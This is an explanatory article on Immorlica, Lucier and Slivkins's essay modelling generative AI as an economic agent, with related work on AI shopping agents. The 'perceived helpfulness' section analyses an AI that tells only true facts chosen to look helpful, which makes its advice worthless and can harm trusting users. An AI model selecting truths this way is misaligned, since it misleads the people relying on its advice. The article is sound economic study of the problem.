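# "Generative AI as Economic Agents": the 2024 essay by Nicole Immorlica, Brendan Lucier and Aleksandrs Slivkins

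## What does the essay mean by calling generative AI an economic agent?

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* is a theoretical essay by Nicole Immorlica, Brendan Lucier and Aleksandrs Slivkins on how economists should represent systems such as ChatGPT in their models. It was posted as a preprint in June 2024 and published that year in *SIGecom Exchanges*, the newsletter of a professional group for research on economics and computation; dblp lists it in volume 22, number 1, pages 93 to 109. All three authors work at Microsoft Research. Immorlica studies behavior in online systems, markets and games, Lucier works on microeconomic theory and theoretical computer science, and Slivkins works on machine learning theory and algorithmic economics. Immorlica has also been a professor at Yale since 2025, according to her Microsoft staff profile.

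The title suggests something broader than the model. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins do not forecast AI systems that trade, bargain or run firms by themselves. Their AI is a consultant: it exchanges messages with one person, and that person then decides what to do. It has limited agency, in the sense that the AI controls its replies while the human user makes, or can veto, every action that matters. (All three later joined Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, to write about systems that do act for people.)

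### From background to player

An economic model of how several people interact starts with a list of players. Each player has some information, a set of possible actions, and a payoff, which is a number that ranks outcomes by that player's preferences. Game theory studies what players do when one player's payoff depends on the others' choices. Anything in the model that isn't a player, such as the weather or the price of steel, is background. Economists have traditionally treated AI as background too, in two ways.

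One approach is to treat AI as something that makes work cheaper. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) split the economy into tasks and estimated the economy-wide gain from the share of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on each. The working-paper version estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, roughly output per unit of labor and capital combined, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. AI in this model only lowers the cost of tasks and has no information or aims.

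The other way is to treat AI as a source of information. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) described machine learning as a technology of prediction, which uses existing data to fill in missing information. They held that a prediction has no value until somebody uses it to make a decision. One of their examples, Google's Smart Reply, does something close to what a chatbot does. It scans an incoming email and offers three possible answers, and within weeks of becoming a default in Gmail in 2018 it generated 10 percent of all Gmail responses. Agrawal and colleagues treated the three suggestions as predictions and asked whose labor they would replace or enhance. They did not ask why the software offers those three answers and no others, a question that matters little for a menu of short replies.

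Software matters more once it can write the whole letter, or advise against sending one. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins argue that such AI is "sometimes best modeled as an economic agent", a player in its own right. They give three reasons. A generative model has an information set, which is the information it has about the state of the world. It has a space of possible replies, which correspond to a person's actions. And it has preferences, though these are only implicit and come from training. A trained model readily produces some replies and hardly ever produces others, and an economist can describe that tendency as a ranking.

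These grounds alone would also make a thermostat an agent. It has information (the temperature of the room), a choice of two actions and, in the same implicit sense, a preference for 20 degrees. But economists don't need to count it as a player, because its rule is simple enough to treat as part of the environment. The word "sometimes" is therefore an important limit on the claim. Describing a system as an agent is useful when nobody can write down its rule and when its ranking of replies may differ from what serves the person reading them.

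"Generative AI as Economic Agents" holds that it is increasingly useful to represent AI as an agent. Such a representation can describe a model's behavior usefully while leaving open what goes on inside it. Economists already treat firms this way when they model a firm as seeking profit without supposing that it has a mind. Representing a language model as an agent is also compatible with saying that it only predicts text and wants nothing, because training determines which continuations are likely and a ranking of replies summarizes the result. If the replies showed no stable pattern, there would be no ranking to write down, and the objection that the model only predicts text would hold.

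Immorlica and colleagues see the AI in three roles. An assistant carries out a task that the user sets, such as drafting a letter. An analyst works on information to help the user understand a situation. A strategist advises the user on what to choose. The older approaches can handle much of what assistants and analysts do, since assistants mostly save effort and analysts mostly inform. They are less useful for strategists, because a strategist's advice can be no better than its ranking of the options.

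### The model, step by step

In the formal model, people play an ordinary game, and each has an AI to consult before acting. Suppose a tomato grower and several others in the district must each decide in spring whether to plant now or wait.

1. Nature, the game theorist's name for chance, draws the state ω (omega). The state is the set of facts that bear on everyone's payoffs and that the players may know only in part. For the growers it is whether a late frost will come.
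2. User *i* and the AI consultant that serves user *i* each learn something about ω, and they need not learn the same thing. The grower knows how cold the low end of the field gets. The AI has the region's weather records.
3. The two exchange messages. The ordered record of the exchange is the transcript, τᵢ (tau), and producing it costs the user cᵢ(τᵢ) in time, attention or money.
4. The user picks an action aᵢ: plant or wait.
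5. The user receives uᵢ(a, ω) − cᵢ(τᵢ), and the AI receives vᵢ(τᵢ, ω).

The plain letter *a* in the user's payoff stands for the whole list of actions, one for each user. This makes the situation a game, because each user's payoff depends on what the others do. For example, early tomatoes sell for less if every grower in the district has planted early.

A strategy in this game is a complete plan. The user's strategy covers what to type and then what to do, given everything learned so far, and the AI's covers what to reply to each possible message. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for every player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Formally, the word "agent" in the title means only that the AI is one of these players, so in equilibrium its replies must be the best available as measured by vᵢ, just as the grower's decision must be the best available as measured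 by uᵢ and cᵢ.

The ranking that vᵢ represents still matters to the user. A grower who knows roughly what vᵢ rewards will take that into account when reading a reply, as a shopper does when a salesperson praises a product. The same sentence can be very useful or useless depending on the ranking behind it. The essay's four numerical examples build on this.

### Why the AI's payoff stops at the transcript

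The user's payoff includes the list of actions *a*, but the AI's payoff includes neither those actions nor the grower's harvest. The essay therefore assumes that the AI's payoff depends only on the facts and on what the conversation contains, and not on anything that happens after the conversation ends.

The assumption follows from how a chat model gets its preferences. Developers collect human ratings of replies and adjust the model toward the replies that people rate highly. Raters see the conversation but not the results of following the advice. This training can therefore give the model a ranking of conversations by perceived helpfulness, meaning how useful the advice looks when it is given, which may be quite different from how well it turns out.

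Because vᵢ can depend on ω, the formula can describe a consultant with a reason to be honest. For example, vᵢ may be higher for a frost warning when frost is coming, as it would be if raters checked forecasts against the records. But vᵢ could also be independent of ω and higher for confident, agreeable prose. Preferences are misaligned when vᵢ ranks the possible replies differently from the user's interest, and the formula permits any degree of misalignment, including none.

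This definition rules out an adviser that gains from the grower's mistakes. Given what the grower has typed so far, the AI's best final reply is the same whether the grower will follow it, ignore it or do the reverse, because the AI has no stake in the planting. It can still mislead the grower, but only because misleading text scores well. The definition covers a model that a seed company has tuned to praise its seeds, since the praise is in the transcript, but not a model that earns a commission when the grower buys them.

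The same criterion applies to newer training methods. Developers often train models on checkable results, such as whether the code in a reply passes its tests. This satisfies the assumption because passing depends only on the reply and the facts, which are both already in vᵢ(τᵢ, ω). Training on the user's later behavior, such as whether they bought something or came back the next day, would violate it.

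Both older approaches are special cases of this model. If the AI's replies follow a fixed rule that the user knows, or if vᵢ always ranks the most informative truthful reply first, the AI does not act strategically. The transcript is then a signal about ω that the user obtains at cost cᵢ(τᵢ), as in Agrawal and colleagues' account, where AI supplies a prediction that informs a human decision. The cost-cutting view applies when the user learns nothing new from the transcript but uses it to complete a task, such as a letter that takes ten minutes of conversation instead of two hours of writing.

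Even then, other players may react. An employer learns something from a careful application partly because writing one takes effort. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that conveys information because it requires effort or money. When everyone can write letters with little effort, employers learn less from them, so the effort saved is no longer the only effect.

### How the model differs from existing theory

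Economists have studied reliance on better-informed parties for decades. Delegation theory, contract design and Bayesian persuasion all come close to describing an AI consultant, but in each of them the informed party's payoff depends on the action someone finally takes or on its outcome.

In delegation theory, a principal relies on an informed agent to choose or propose an action. The principal cannot pay the agent by results, so it restricts which actions are acceptable. Bengt Holmström laid the theory's foundations in 1978. In the model, as summarized in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), the principal announces a set of permitted actions, the agent observes the state and picks from the set, and both receive payoffs that depend on the action and the state. Holmström found that the agent should get more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's.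 In a later version, the agent proposes an action and the principal accepts or refuses it, like an investor with a financial adviser who has no contractual share in the returns. Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg showed in 2018 that a principal who announces a suitable threshold in advance can secure at least half of what it would get with full information.

All this works because the adviser wants a proposal to be accepted, so ruling some proposals out changes what the adviser proposes. An AI consultant with the payoff vᵢ(τᵢ, ω) loses nothing when the user disregards its advice. Refusal therefore doesn't change what it advises unless the user types the refusal into the conversation, making it part of the transcript.

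Contract design is the study of how payments that depend on outcomes can give an agent a reason to exert effort. In an example from *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), the agent can idle at no cost, work at a cost of 1 or work hard at a cost of 2. The principal, who pays the agent, sees the outcome but not the effort. The best outcome is worth 7 to the principal. Ordinary work achieves it half the time and hard work five times in six; otherwise the outcome is worth 1. Paying 3 for the best outcome and nothing for any other is just enough to induce hard work, and it leaves the principal with 3.5 on average.

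The agent in that example gets the payment minus the cost of the action, so money influences what it does, but vᵢ includes no payment. Dütting and colleagues suggest outcome-based pay for AI, with the fee for a marketing agent depending on profit or audience engagement instead of the number of tokens (the small chunks of text by which providers often bill). But the fee would go to the company that runs the model, and would change the replies only if the company responded by training or instructing the model differently.

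Bayesian persuasion is the study of how a sender should design the information that a rational receiver gets before acting. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced it in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor who gains from every conviction and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The judge initially believes there is a 30 percent chance that a defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one three times in seven. After an incriminating result, the judge believes the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing that only 30 percent of all defendants are guilty.

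The three-in-seven figure comes from the judge's threshold. If the judge required 60 percent confidence, the prosecutor's best choice would be two in seven, and the conviction rate would fall to 50 percent. Kamenica and Gentzkow write the sender's payoff as v(a, ω), where a is the receiver's action. In the essay's vᵢ(τᵢ, ω), the transcript τᵢ replaces the action, and the AI consultant has no threshold to aim for.

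In mechanism design and market design, practitioners choose the rules of a game or market so that self-interested behavior leads to good outcomes. Dütting and colleagues, contrasting this work with contracts, say the usual aim is to make players report truthfully. These fields normally take the players' preferences as given. This assumption is too strict for an AI consultant, since a developer can change its preferences, vᵢ, by retraining the model.

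### A player in the game, or a stand-in for people

Another line of research also puts language models into economic games, but does so to learn about people. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) use a model in place of a human subject and call it *Homo silicus*. In one experiment, they gave GPT-4 a political outlook, from socialist to libertarian, and asked it whether it was fair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. The left-leaning personas judged the increase unfair, the right-leaning ones were more tolerant, and larger increases generally drew more disapproval. They say that studying the models' own behavior is worthwhile but not their focus.

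Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins study the AI's own behavior. Their AI consultant takes part in the game alongside the human and does not simulate a person. They treat the simulations as supporting evidence, but only for the fairly narrow point that a model's answers can be orderly enough to describe by preferences. Horton and colleagues ran dictator games, in which one player alone decides how much each side gets. A model told to care only about equity chose the equitable outcomes, and one told to be self-interested chose what paid it most. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, some models without any such instruction chose the outcome with the largest total, while others tended to be selfish. One would expect such differences if training leaves different implicit preferences in different models.

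Because a user's instruction can easily change a model's replies, for instance from generous to selfish, no single ranking of replies will describe the model. The ranking has to cover whole transcripts, including the user's messages, as vᵢ(τᵢ, ω) does.

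## How can an AI consultant leave its user no better off?

Having an AI consultant available cannot hurt someone who decides alone and understands what it is likely to say and why, because they can always ignore it. Harm to such a user must come through other people, who know that the AI makes some kind of effort easier and change what they do in response. Misaligned preferences are a separate problem, which can make advice useless, or even harmful to a user who misreads it. The appendix to *Generative AI as Economic Agents* illustrates both problems with small numerical examples, after a simpler one in which the user gains.

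### An email that takes less thought

A user wants to send the right email, which is worth 5. Thinking it through always produces the right email but takes 4 in effort, leaving 5 − 4 = 1. Asking an AI that is right nine times in ten yields 2.5 on average. Correct emails contribute 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to that average, and the mistakes and asking the AI together subtract 2. The user would go back to thinking only if these losses exceeded 3.5.

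The user is better off by 1.5, even though the share of correct emails has fallen from 100 percent to 90. The user could still have sent only correct emails, but doing so was not worth it to them. The lower accuracy is therefore not evidence that the user was careless or that the AI misled anyone.

The lost accuracy may have been worth more to the people who receive the emails, whom the example leaves out. Over a hundred emails, the sender gains 150 and makes ten more mistakes. If each extra mistake causes the recipient a loss of more than 15, the total loss exceeds the sender's gain. Recipients may also start to rely less on what they read, which could reduce the sender's gain.

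### A letter that is too easy to write

In the next example, the reader does react. A professor writes to an employer about a student who is either strong or typical, and only the professor knows which. The professor wants any student to get the job, especially a strong one, while the employer wants only strong students. Writing a strong letter takes the professor 4 units of effort without AI and 1 with it.

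These values reproduce the essay's results. One student in three is strong. The professor values a job for a strong student at 12 and a job for a typical student at 6. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a typical one. An ordinary letter takes no effort to write and never leads to a job.

If the professor wrote strong letters only for strong students, the employer would hire everyone who had one, and the professor could gain 6 − 4 = 2 by writing one for a typical student too. If the professor wrote strong letters for everybody, the letters would carry no information, and the employer would hire nobody because two in three students are typical. In the equilibrium between these extremes, both sides mix, meaning that they choose at random with fixed probabilities. People mix only when their options are equally good for them, and that condition determines both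 probabilities.

- The employer must find hiring and not hiring equally good after reading a strong letter, so half of the students with strong letters must be strong. Since all the strong students have one, half of the typical students must have one as well.
- The professor must find it equally good to write or not to write a strong letter for a typical student. If *q* is the chance that a strong letter leads to a job, then 6*q* = 4 without AI, so *q* = 2/3. With AI, 6*q* = 1, so *q* = 1/6.

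The professor gains nothing on average from typical students, because the benefit of a strong letter for one of them equals its cost. A strong student gives the professor a payoff of 12 × 2/3 − 4 = 4 without AI and 12 × 1/6 − 1 = 1 with it. One student in three is strong, so the professor's average payoff per student is 4/3 without AI and 1/3 with it.

| | Strong letter costs 4 | Strong letter costs 1 |
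|---|---|---|
| Chance that a strong letter leads to a job | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Chance that a strong student gets the job | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Chance that a typical student gets the job | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Professor's average payoff | 4/3 | 1/3 |

The letter now takes a quarter of the effort to write, but the professor's payoff has also fallen to a quarter of what it was. The employer's payoff stays the same, since hiring on a strong letter breaks even in both cases. Students of both types lose in the same proportion, though this is a feature of the example. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates a model of freelance hiring from platform data. In that model, removing written signals makes employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

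The professor would be better off without the AI but can't credibly give it up. Suppose the professor promises to write every letter unaided, and the employer believes it and hires on two strong letters in three. A strong letter written secretly with AI for a typical student would then yield 6 × 2/3 − 1 = 3. The professor would want to write one for every student, and the average payoff would rise to 13/3. The employer can work this out and so disregards the promise. Keeping the promise anyway doesn't help, because when the employer hires on only one strong letter in six, an unaided letter for a strong student yields 12 × 1/6 − 4 = −2. The professor is worse off, even without using the AI, because the employer knows it is available.

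The AI writes exactly the letter the professor asks for, so its preferences don't contribute to this loss. Any other device that made strong letters easy to write would have the same effect.

Making letters easier to write doesn't always hurt the professor, as two variations on the example (neither of them in the essay) show. If a strong letter takes 8 units of effort, the professor writes one only for strong students, the employer hires all of them, and the professor averages (12 − 8)/3 = 4/3. Cutting the effort to 6 raises that average to 2, because writing a strong letter for a typical student is still not worthwhile. Below 6, the professor is tempted to write strong letters for typical students too, and the average starts to fall. The other variation keeps the original effort of 4 for typical students but lets the AI cut it to 1 for strong ones, perhaps because the AI needs real achievements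 to work with. The employer still hires on two strong letters in three, and the professor's average rises from 4/3 to 7/3.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models the quality of a pitch as the sum of the sender's effort, expertise, boost from AI and random noise. The evaluator knows that AI is available but not how much it helped any one sender. The paper proves that access to AI makes the evaluator's judgments more accurate if the boost is strongly related to expertise, positively or negatively, and less accurate otherwise. If experts gain much more from AI than others do, they stand out further. If they gain much less, a highly polished pitch suggests inexperience, which also helps the evaluator.

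The result also depends on what a message is supposed to do. *How will Generative AI impact Communication?* (Gans, 2024) compares two models. In one, senders can put effort into making a message easier to absorb. AI reduces the effort needed, and senders always gain, but readers can lose once people with worthless messages find the effort worthwhile too. In the other, a pure signaling model, readers look for evidence of effort, and AI makes effort harder to recognize. Less communication gets through, and senders with valuable messages lose. A recommendation letter resembles the second case if employers read it mainly for evidence that the professor made an effort. If they read it for facts about the student, AI that helps the professor present those facts clearly could help everyone.

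### True facts, chosen for how helpful they look

Misaligned preferences can make advice worthless even when there is no third party to react. In the essay's example of perceived helpfulness, the user must accept or refuse something with two features, such as a flat with a location and a state of repair. Each feature is good or bad with equal probability, independently of the other. Accepting gains the user 2 if both features are good and loses 1 if exactly one is bad. Accepting is also a mistake if both are bad. Refusing yields 0. The AI knows both features and truthfully tells the user about one of them.

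The AI's payoff is how helpful the user perceives its advice to be, measured here by the gain the user expects on reading it. After hearing that one feature is good, a user who takes the news at face value thinks the other is equally likely to be good or bad, so accepting appears to be worth (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2. After hearing that one feature is bad, the user refuses and sees no gain from the advice. The AI therefore maximizes its payoff by mentioning a good feature whenever there is one.

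A rational user knows this and interprets the message accordingly. The AI reports one good feature, as in "The location is good," whether both features are good or only one is. These three combinations are equally likely, so accepting is worth (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0, the same as refusing. If the AI mentions a bad feature, both must be bad, and the user refuses. Every statement is true and the user understands exactly how the AI chose it, yet the advice is worth nothing, so any time or money spent asking for it would be wasted.

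A truthful AI can still choose which truth to tell, and the value of its advice depends on that choice. The table extends the essay's example to two other truthful rules.

| What the AI reveals | AI's average score | Value to a rational user |
|---|---|---|
| A good feature if there is one | 3/8 | 0 |
| Always the first feature | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A bad feature if there is one | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The score is 1/2 multiplied by how often the AI reports a good feature, which is three times in four under the top rule, half the time under the middle one and one time in four under the bottom one. The rules with lower scores are worth more to the user. Under the middle rule, good news about the first feature leaves even odds on the second, so accepting is worth 1/2. Good news comes half the time, so the user gains 1/4 on average. Under the bottom rule, good news means that both features are good, so the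 user accepts only when it is right to. The user then gains 2 one time in four, an average of 1/2, which is as much as full knowledge of both features would give. Training that rewards the score would therefore move a model away from the most useful rule.

Fishman and Hagerty (1990) showed in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* that when an informed party can prove some but not all of what it knows, limiting its choice of what to disclose can make disclosure more informative. Moving from the top rule to the middle one has this effect because an AI that must describe the first feature has no choice of feature to abuse. The bottom rule gives the AI as much discretion as the top rule, but it is worth more than either of the others because the AI uses that discretion to warn the user.

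Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, analyzed almost the same situation, but with an adviser who always wants the listener to accept a request. The listener should accept only if two features of the request are both good, but can check only one. An employer is in this position if they want a worker with a good record in two previous jobs but have time to interview only one former boss. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that, whatever rule the listener adopts, the chances of a wrong decision add up to at least one across three kinds of adviser: those with both features good, those with only the first good and those with only the second good. With the payoffs used here, this limits the listener to 1/4 on average, which they can get by always checking the first feature. The listener can't reach 1/2 because an adviser who wants a yes would never volunteer a bad feature.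 The AI consultant has no stake in the user's choice, so it would volunteer one if its training rewarded that.

Now suppose that the user takes each fact at face value instead of seeing through the AI, and that the top payoff is 1.9 instead of 2, another change to the essay's example. With this payoff, a rational user refuses whatever the AI reports and gets 0. The trusting user accepts after every piece of good news, gaining 1.9 in a quarter of cases and losing 1 in half of them, for an average of 0.475 − 0.5 = −0.025. The loss is small because 1.9 is close to the break-even value of 2. It approaches 1/4 as the top payoff falls toward 1. Below 1, even a trusting user would refuse after good news.

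*Strategic Representation* (2022) contains a more general version of this result. Its users see a partial description of an item and judge the item as if the description were complete. They do well when the system that picks the description promotes their interests, but a system that pursues its own interests can drive their payoffs arbitrarily low. In both settings the damage depends on misplaced trust. A rational user who faces the AI alone can always refuse, so their payoff before subtracting the cost of asking is never below zero. The professor in the letter example has no such protection, because the employer's response changes what a letter written without AI can achieve.

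### Search by an AI with a penalty

In the remaining example, the user wants an email with some humor and tells the AI how much humor matters, as a weight between 0 and 1. The AI returns the email with the highest score. The score is the email's value under the stated weight, minus a penalty that isn't part of the user's payoff. Developers often train chat models with such a penalty to keep a model's replies close to what it would have written before the training.

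An example with simpler numbers than the essay's shows how a user can gain by exaggerating a preference. Suppose there are only two emails, one all humor and one all business. A user whose true weight on humor is 0.79 values them at 0.79 and 0.21. If the funny email carries a penalty of 0.7 and the user reports honestly, it scores only 0.09, so the AI returns the business email. The funny email wins once the stated weight exceeds 0.85, so by claiming 0.9 the user gets an email worth 0.79 instead of 0.21. A user with the same true weight also gains by exaggerating in the essay's own two-email case.

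Users of such an AI sometimes do better to understate what they want than to overstate it. Suppose the same user's AI has four possible emails to choose from. As the stated weight rises, the AI switches from one email to the next at about 0.70, 0.74 and 0.86, each time to one that leans further toward humor. An honest report of 0.79 returns an email worth 0.935 to the user. Exaggerating to anything above 0.86 returns one worth only 0.79, while understating the weight as 0.71 returns one worth 1.008.

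When the user reports honestly, the AI does not return the email worth 1.008. That email is worth 0.073 more than the one the AI returns, but its penalty is larger by more than 0.073. It is also the less humorous of the two, so it looks better by comparison when the user states a lower weight, and just below 0.74 its advantage exceeds the difference in penalties. The AI returns it only for stated weights in a band about 0.04 wide, so the user has to choose the weight carefully.

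A user who had learned to exaggerate from the two-email case would do 0.145 worse here than by reporting honestly. To know which way to misport and by how much, the user must know which emails the AI is choosing among and how it penalizes each one. A user who knew this would have little need for the AI to search. Without the penalty, the user would gain nothing by misreporting, because an honest report would return the email they like best.

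The loss in this example is relative to what the same AI could have delivered. An email worth 0.935 may still be much better than anything the user would have written alone, so the overall benefit from AI could still be large. But the example shows that misaligned preferences can lead the AI to return the wrong email and give the user a reason to write the wrong instructions.

### What follows from examples with chosen numbers

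A single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, so the examples establish that easier writing can hurt the writer and that advice consisting only of relevant truths can be worthless. They don't show how often such harm occurs. According to the appendix, the numbers in the search example are chosen, and a footnote in the essay explains that the discussion concentrates on harms "only for ease of presentation".

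Some results depend more on their exact numbers than others. In the perceived-helpfulness example, the advice is worthless to a rational user whenever the top payoff is 2 or less, so the result holds for a range of values. With a top payoff of 3, the same AI with the same preferences is worth 1/4 to the user, a third of what full knowledge would bring. The letter example is more sensitive, since reducing the effort of writing a letter from 8 to 6 helps the professor, but reducing it from 4 to 1 hurts the professor. Estimating how common the harm is would require measuring how much effort real letters take, how employers respond to them, and what a given model has been trained to prefer.

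## What research does the essay call for, and what have its authors done since?

In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins follow their examples with research questions on equilibrium analysis, market design and algorithm design, and then suggest three ways to extend the model. Since then they have worked mainly on one of those extensions, AI that searches, negotiates and buys for people.

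### Questions about the model as it stands

In equilibrium analysis, researchers take the AI's design as fixed and work out what happens once people have it, including whether users gain overall, which of them gain most, and whether existing biases grow or shrink. Where a game has several equilibria, AI might also affect which one people settle on. For example, if every tomato grower in a district consults the same model, they may all plant in the same week and get a poor price.

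The essay also raises questions about reputation and commitment. A reputation for careful work is harder to build if careful-looking work is easy to produce. AI could make commitments either less or more credible. The professor in the letter example can't credibly promise to write unaided, but a motorist's threat to contest every parking fine becomes more believable once an AI can draft the appeals.

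Market design covers both the AI consultants and the markets in which people use them. A designer can choose how a consultant exchanges messages with its user and which outcomes it prefers, either for one AI while the others stay fixed or for all of them together. A platform's owner can choose whether to supply its own AI and whether to design that AI and the market's rules together. Immorlica and colleagues also ask whether the best rules might make AI use mandatory or put people without it at a disadvantage. For example, a job site that receives too many polished cover letters might switch to long, tailored questionnaires, which would take an applicant with AI a few minutes and anyone else an evening.

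Algorithm design concerns how a user should phrase requests, how the AI should search for a reply, and how much average performance to give up for reliability or lower cost. The user who understated a taste for humor to get a better email faced this kind of tradeoff, because the gain was small and a slightly wrong number would have erased it.

### Three ways to extend the model

One extension gives the AI more power to act, or lets it talk to other AIs and people. The essay's example is an AI that screens résumés and rejects some candidates without asking anyone. An economist could still treat each rejection as the employer's own act, under a sign-off policy the employer controls. As delegation spreads, it may become more natural to treat the AI as taking actions of its own.

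Another extension adds platforms built for AIs. A job site might offer a data feed designed for the AIs that advise applicants or screen them. Modeling this would require specifying who pays for the feed and how the site earns money from it.

The remaining extension covers how the AI is made. Firms that train models need data, much of it from people who write, draw or record for a living. Those people's earnings affect what they produce, and the sites that host their work decide whether to sell or protect it. These choices affect what the AI knows and what its training rewards.

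### Immorlica's remarks in December 2024

Six months after the preprint, the Microsoft Research Podcast's *Ideas* (2024) series released an interview in which Immorlica touched on all three extensions. Immorlica's main worry was that the companies that make AI might have different objectives from the people who use it. The essay's formal model doesn't include such a company, which could cause misalignment on purpose. In the essay's examples, misalignment is a by-product of how developers score replies.

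Immorlica also described a personal AI that notices a day of back-to-back meetings, orders a suitable sandwich from a restaurant's AI and arranges delivery with a third AI. Immorlica expected such agents soon, and they could bypass platforms like Amazon, Spotify and Uber. How markets with these agents would work and make money was still an open question.

On the Microsoft Research Podcast, Immorlica described unfinished work with Lucier, Nageeb Ali and Meena Jagadeesan that bears on training data. In their model, nobody uses AI while it is very expensive. As it gets cheaper, it first helps content creators make better and more personal work at lower cost. When it becomes very cheap, consumers generate their own content and drive the creators out of the market. That could also hurt the AI, which may need new human work to learn from. One possible response is to raise the cost of AI artificially,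 as a minimum wage does for labor, but Immorlica left it to policymakers to decide whether the outcome is bad.

### "The Agentic Economy"

Rothschild and colleagues developed the sandwich scenario into a general argument in May 2025, and *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published a version in February 2026. They imagine that each consumer has an assistant agent, each business has a service agent, and the two deal with each other directly. Few public products worked this way at the time. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, for example, served only Amazon's customers. General-purpose agents could click through other companies' websites but could get only the information those sites displayed. A caterer whose website had only a contact form still had to answer unusual requests by hand.

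Their main distinction is between unscripted and unrestricted communication. Language models make unscripted communication possible by letting two agents discuss a request that no web form covers. Communication is unrestricted if an agent may talk to any other agent, which depends on who controls access. In an "agentic walled garden", a company provides the assistant and limits which businesses it can reach, much as app stores do with software. In an open "web of agents", any agent can deal with any other, as browsers and websites do.

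The owner of a walled garden can screen out fraud and insure customers against an agent's mistakes, but can also charge heavily for access. An open web spreads power more widely, but it needs shared standards and a way to find trustworthy agents, which no single company can supply.

Rothschild and colleagues also expect a change in what businesses compete for. Advertising is valuable today because people have time to consider only a few products. An assistant could contact a huge number of sellers, so attention would be less scarce, while reliable human feedback on which sellers are good would become more valuable. They call this a move from an attention economy to a preference economy. Businesses might offer early customers lower prices in return for feedback. But they think paid placement is very likely to survive where a strong intermediary controls the rankings.

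The article contains no formal model and no data. Its ten authors, who all work at Microsoft, prefer openness. In Microsoft's *Opening digital markets so AI can shop — and negotiate — for you*, Rothschild warns that walled gardens would mean less welfare and opportunity for society. The article names the company's Copilot among the assistants that could become a walled garden.

### An experiment with simulated shoppers

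In October 2025 a larger Microsoft group that included all three of the essay's authors tested such a market in simulation. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) let language models act as assistant agents for customers and service agents for restaurants or building contractors. An assistant could search, send messages, receive order proposals and pay. The larger of the two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

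Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. The customer's payoff was that value minus the price paid. The researchers told each assistant to maximize this payoff, then summed the payoffs to measure consumer welfare.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. The commercial models did worse in a more realistic version, where the assistants wrote their own queries and worked through pages of results, but they still beat a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored amenities. Talking to the businesses therefore gave the assistants useful information beyond menus and prices.

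When the number of search results rose from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on the longer list.

The assistants also tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast responses over quality, although the advantage was 4.5-fold in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. Taking the first offer doesn't hurt a customer if later ones are no better, but it could lead businesses to invest in speed instead of better food or lower prices.

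All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages describe systems that developers have since replaced. The experiment shows how such a market can fail and provides a way to test newer models.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the lost welfare to the agents' mistakes rather than to misaligned incentives. The essay's framework suggests that if training has left a model with a tendency to finish quickly, an economist could represent that tendency as a preference for short transcripts rather than as a mistake. More capable models should make fewer mistakes, but they would keep a preference for finishing quickly unless developers changed the training.

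### When better search makes a market forget

The simulated businesses started fresh in every run, with no reviews from earlier customers. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), by a group including Lucier, Immorlica and Slivkins, studies what happens when customers learn from earlier ones. The group wrote the paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026 and revised it in November.

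Consumers arrive one at a time and choose among a fixed set of firms. A firm meets a consumer's need only if it passes a series of tests, called screens. The consumer can pay to check some screens before buying, such as whether a caterer is free on the right date. Others, such as whether the food is good, become clear only afterwards. Each consumer sees a record of earlier results, inspects the most promising firm first and buys from the first one that passes inspection.

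In the simplest version, inspecting a firm costs *c*, the firm passes with probability π, and a firm that passes satisfies the consumer with probability *Q*. If success is worth *V* and the price is *P*, inspection is worthwhile when π(*VQ* − *P*) is greater than *c*. Consumers don't know the true probabilities, so they estimate them from the record. A few unlucky results can push the estimates so low that nobody inspects the firm again. Consumers then get no new evidence to correct the mistake, so the market loses the firm permanently.

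Lucier and colleagues prove that lower search costs help consumers in the long run. Inspections reveal the same information whatever they cost, so consumers hold the same beliefs about a firm after a given number of them. The cost affects only how bad a firm's record must be before everyone stops inspecting it. If consumers would abandon a firm when search costs are low, they would also abandon it when costs are high. With lower costs, they therefore end up with at least as many firms to choose from and pay less to inspect them.

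More informative search, which moves a test from after the purchase to before it, has less predictable effects. A single caterer can illustrate the numbers in the paper's proof. Everyone knows that the caterer can handle two-thirds of customers' dietary needs and cooks well three times in four, but nobody knows whether the caterer is free 99 percent or 1 percent of the time. The two figures at first seem equally likely, and the true one is 99 percent. A successful meal is worth 1, the price is zero and an inspection costs 0.2.

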